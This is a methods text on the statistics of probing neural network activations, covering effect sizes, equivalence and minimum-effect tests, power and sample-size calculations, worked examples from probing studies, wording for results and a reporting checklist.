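Whether an effect is too small to matter depends on the context. Krishnamachari gives Cohen's benchmarks for d (0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large) but treats them as rough guides. They work poorly for comparing probes applied to different amounts of text. Averaging four tokens with independent noise would raise a probe's accuracy from 60 to 69 percent, so a probe with 60 percent accuracy on one token may have found a stronger signal than one with 69 percent on a whole response. Researchers should therefore report what text the probe was applied to, and they should decide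 beforehand how large an effect would matter.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest magnitude that would matter for the claim. Krishnamachari recommends setting such margins before seeing the data and basing them on something substantive, such as an energy budget or a known noise floor, instead of picking a round number.

A researcher can estimate a noise floor by running the same procedure in a control condition where the property can't be present and recording the scores, as Li and Kim did to set their 5 percent margin. This protects against artefacts of the procedure, but an effect can exceed the noise floor and still be too small to matter.

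If the claim is that a property is easier to read from a layer than from the input, the layer's probe has to beat a probe on the input embeddings. When the input probe scores 70 percent, a score of 65 percent from a deep layer doesn't support the claim, no matter how far it is above chance. The researcher still has to decide how large an improvement over 70 percent would be worth reporting.

A researcher building a monitor can work out the effect size it needs from its intended use. Suppose reviewers can check about 100 of the 10,000 messages a system handles each day, harmful messages are rare, and the monitor must catch at least half of them. It can flag only about 1 percent of harmless messages. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The monitor will catch half the harmful messages only if their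 mean is at least that high, so d must be at least 2.33, which corresponds to an AUC of Φ(2.33/√2) = 0.95. An AUC of 0.90 would be too low for this monitor, although it would be impressive in many other studies.

Sometimes none of these gives a defensible margin. The researcher can then report the interval and let readers apply their own.

### Testing against a margin

Suppose the smallest effect of interest is five percentage points, so the margin runs from 45 to 55 percent. An ordinary test checks whether accuracy is above 50 percent, a *minimum-effect test* checks whether it is above 55 percent, and an *equivalence test* checks whether it is between 45 and 55 percent.

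Suppose a probe labels 600 of 1,000 items correctly. The null hypothesis for the minimum-effect test is that the true accuracy is 55 percent or less. At 55 percent, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or 1.57 percentage points. The observed accuracy of 60 percent is 3.2 standard errors above 55 percent (p = 0.0007), so the probe passes the test.

Another probe labels 10,400 of 20,000 items correctly, or 52.0 percent. For the equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that its true accuracy lies outside the margin, and the researcher has to reject both sides. The result is 8.5 standard errors below 55 percent and about 20 above 45 percent, so this probe's accuracy is within five points of chance. It is also 5.7 standard errors above 50 percent. There is no contradiction in an effect that is clearly real and clearly smaller than the margin. (The lower side matters because a probe that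 is reliably wrong has also found information.)

The confidence interval gives both answers without a separate calculation. Krishnamachari's rule for equivalence requires the whole 95 percent interval to lie inside the margin. This is slightly stricter than two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, which correspond to a 90 percent interval.

| Correct labels | 95% interval | Above 50%? | Above 55%? | Between 45% and 55%? |
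|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 57.0–63.0% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 263 of 478 | 50.5–59.4% | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| 10,400 of 20,000 | 51.3–52.7% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 204 of 400 | 46.1–55.9% | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

More data would help with the second and fourth rows but not the third, because a probe with a true accuracy of 52 percent becomes less likely to pass the minimum-effect test as the sample grows. Testing against a margin therefore removes the main objection to collecting data until p is below 0.001.

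### What a null result rules out

The fourth row is not significant, but it doesn't show that the property is undecodable. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. For a one-sided 5 percent test on n independent items, half from each class,

minimum detectable accuracy ≈ 50 + 124/√n percent.

With 400 items, the lowest accuracy the test would probably detect is about 56 percent. A probe with a true accuracy of 52 percent would miss significance in four out of five such studies. "Not decodable" should therefore be replaced with something like "we found no evidence of decodability, in a test that would probably have detected an accuracy of 56 percent". With 10,000 items, the lowest accuracy the test would probably detect falls to 51.2 percent.

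The minimum detectable effect describes the design. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative. Its upper limit is 55.9 percent for 204 correct labels out of 400 but only 52.4 percent for 190, although the minimum detectable effect is the same in both cases.

Correlated items can raise the limit greatly. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) audited AeroIntent, a benchmark in which models classify a drone's intent from video. They tested whether linear probes could predict the drone's radial velocity, the speed at which it approaches or recedes, from video features. The 176 sequences came from only 22 flight programs, each rendered eight times. On programs outside the training data, the highest positive correlation between predicted and actual velocity from their main probes was 0.080 (p = 0.747).

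Su and Zhang estimated by simulation, shuffling whole programs and correcting for seven probes, that the minimum detectable correlation was 0.599. With 176 independent sequences, it would have been about 0.26. The study could therefore easily have missed a correlation of 0.5, which would explain a quarter of the variance in velocity.

The figure of 0.599 is only approximate. At a true correlation of 0.30, the simulation detected nothing in 200 attempts, even with an uncorrected 5 percent threshold, though a valid test would reject the null hypothesis about ten times in 200 even with no correlation. On the real data, the same kind of test gave p = 0.030 for a single video feature with a correlation of 0.257.

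Su and Zhang also treat correlations above 0.599 as excluded, but a test with 80 percent power misses one in five effects of that size. A confidence interval would be a better way to decide which correlations to exclude. If we treat the 22 programs as the independent units, the correlation of 0.080 has a rough 95 percent confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.49.

The study's most useful check was to inject an artificial signal and see whether the probe could find it. When a signal with a correlation of 0.60 was added directly to the probe's inputs, the test detected it 99 percent of the time. The probe never found signals added to the 512 activations before they were compressed to two components, even at a correlation of 0.79, because the compression discarded those signals. A null result depends on the probe as well as the sample size, so the report should describe both.

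A probe's result also depends on the choice of label. Su and Zhang give the example of an activation that stores M², where M is normally distributed around zero. The activation carries information about M, but no probe can predict M better than by always guessing zero, because M and −M produce the same activation. A probe could, however, predict the absolute value of M perfectly.

### How many items to collect

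Krishnamachari gives a formula for the number of independent units in a paired comparison, for a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power:

n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²,

where Δ is the smallest difference of interest and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences in a pilot study. If two probes label the same items, s² is roughly the share of items that only one of them gets right. Suppose that share is 10 percent and a difference of one percentage point would matter. The comparison then needs about 8 × 0.10/0.01² = 8,000 test items. If the items are correlated, the researcher should multiply this by the design effect.

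Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, developed a method specifically for comparing probes.

1. Run both probes on a small pilot dataset and find the difference between their accuracies.
2. Take half of that difference as the largest acceptable error for either probe.
3. Put this error into a generalisation bound, a formula that limits how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one, and solve for the number of training items.
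4. Add validation and test sets in proportion.

For a logistic regression on 768 activations, the number of training items needed is about 384 divided by the square of the difference, expressed as a proportion. That is roughly 22,000 items for a pilot difference of 13 points and over 400,000 for a difference of 3 points.

Zhu and colleagues checked these recommendations with McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers using the items that only one of them gets right. They found that 1,024 training and 256 test items gave enough power to distinguish BERT from a deliberately corrupted copy, but the method recommended 17,331 to 49,647 training items. For distinguishing BERT from the older GloVe embeddings, 16,384 training items were enough, but the recommendations ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million. The recommendations varied so much because the formula squares the pilot difference, which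 itself varied.

Zhu and colleagues also miscount the possible probes, and their bound depends on that number. With 769 weights and 2³² possible values for each, there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ probes, but they multiply 2³² by 769. Correcting this would raise one recommendation from 22,263 to about 7.9 million. The method therefore lacks the theoretical guarantee it appears to have, though it worked in their simulations as a cautious rule of thumb.

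They also warn that some comparisons "collapse", meaning the two probes don't differ and more data can't separate them. They concluded this about a logistic regression and a small neural network after failing to find a significant difference with 16,384 test items. An equivalence test with a stated margin would have supported that conclusion better.

Zhu and colleagues argue against collecting as much data as the budget allows, since many comparisons need fewer items than existing probing datasets contain. This advice is reasonable for the test set, whose size affects only the precision of the score. But more training data can improve the probe itself, so the researcher should plot accuracy against training set size to check whether accuracy has levelled off.

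### The running example written up

In the running example, the probe has a class separation of 0.1 on 20,000 test sentences. Suppose a probe on the input embeddings has an AUC of 0.515 on the same sentences. A full report could read as follows.

> At layer 14, a linear probe distinguished true from false sentences with an AUC of 0.528 (95% interval 0.520 to 0.536; chance is 0.5). The same kind of probe on the input embeddings had an AUC of 0.515, so the gain was 0.013 (0.005 to 0.021). Before testing, we set the smallest gain of interest at 0.05, because a smaller one would not justify monitoring a deep layer instead of the input. The test set contained 20,000 independent sentences, half of them true, each about a different fact. We chose layer 14 from 32 layers on separate validation data and used the test set once. The average probe scores of true and false sentences differed significantly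 (t = 7.1, two-sided p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹²).

The interval for the increment assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUC estimates. In a real study, the researcher would instead compute the interval by resampling the test sentences and recalculating both AUCs each time.

The details about the sentences and layers affect how readers should interpret the score. If the sentences came from 20 templates whose separations varied as in the earlier example, the interval for the AUC would widen to about 0.507 to 0.550. If the researcher had used the test set to pick the best of 32 equally good, independent layers, this selection would have added about 0.008 to the AUC, more than half of the reported increment. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) recommends setting test data aside at the start of a project and using it only once, to measure a single model.

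An abstract has room for only one sentence about this result. An overclaiming version would be:

> Layer 14 robustly encodes truth, with clear separation between true and false sentences (p < 10⁻¹¹).

The data support this one:

> Truth was weakly decodable at layer 14 (AUC 0.528, 95% interval 0.520 to 0.536), slightly better than from the input embeddings (0.515).

The first sentence treats the p-value as a measure of separation, even though the two distributions overlap almost completely. "Robustly" also suggests that the result holds across datasets or networks, but the experiment tested only one of each.

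### Wording for four kinds of result

In this table, "large" means that the estimate exceeds a smallest effect of interest of five percentage points.

| Result | Example | Wording it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Significant and large | 600 of 1,000 correct (57.0–63.0%) | "The probe decoded the property with 60% accuracy, above our 55% minimum." |
| Significant and small | 10,400 of 20,000 correct (51.3–52.7%) | "The property was detectable, but accuracy was only 52%, below our 55% minimum." |
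| Not significant and large | 8 of 10 correct (49–94%) | "The result is inconclusive. Accuracy could be near chance or near perfect." |
| Not significant and small | 204 of 400 correct (46.1–55.9%) | "We did not detect the property, but accuracy could be as high as 56%." |

A larger study can justify a stronger negative statement. With 2,020 of 4,000 items correct, the interval runs from 49.0 to 52.0 percent, so the researcher could write that the probe's accuracy is within five points of chance. If the interval for a significant result includes 55 percent, as with 263 correct out of 478, the researcher should leave open whether the effect is large enough to matter.

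### Evidence for computation and use

All the wording in the table concerns whether the information is present in a form the probe can read. Claiming that the network computes a property requires an increment over both the input embeddings and untrained networks, with an interval for each. The running example has a small increment over the embeddings but no untrained network for comparison, so it can't show that training produced the increment.

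Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomising the weights of one block at a time. If the increment disappears when a particular block is randomised, the network may compute the property in that block. The block may also just pass the information along, so this is weaker evidence of where the computation happens than it seems.

Su and Zhang say that a model uses a property if changing that property, with everything else fixed, changes the distribution of the model's outputs. They couldn't test this on AeroIntent because no two sequences differed only in velocity. Language researchers can come closer to such a test by editing a sentence so that little besides its truth changes. That experiment shows whether the output depends on truth, but not whether it depends on the activations the probe reads. To test that, the researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and compare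 the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

Interventions need the same careful reporting as probe scores, including an effect size such as the change in an answer's probability. "A truth direction" is also safer wording than "the truth direction", because equally accurate probes can have directions with very different effects on the model's answers, as Marks and Tegmark's did.

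### Reporting checklist

1. State whether the claim is that the information is present, that the network computes it, or that the network uses it.
2. Name the network, layer, token position, type of probe and dataset.
3. Give the score on held-out data with its confidence interval and chance level.
4. Give the score of the most relevant baseline on the same items, and the increment with its own interval.
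5. State how many independent units there are and what they are.
6. List every layer, position, probe and dataset tried, including those where the probe failed, and explain how you chose the final one.
7. Give the smallest effect of interest, its justification and when you set it.
8. Name the test and what it shuffled or assumed, and give the exact p-value.
9. For a null result, give the largest effect the data allow and check that the probe can find an injected signal.
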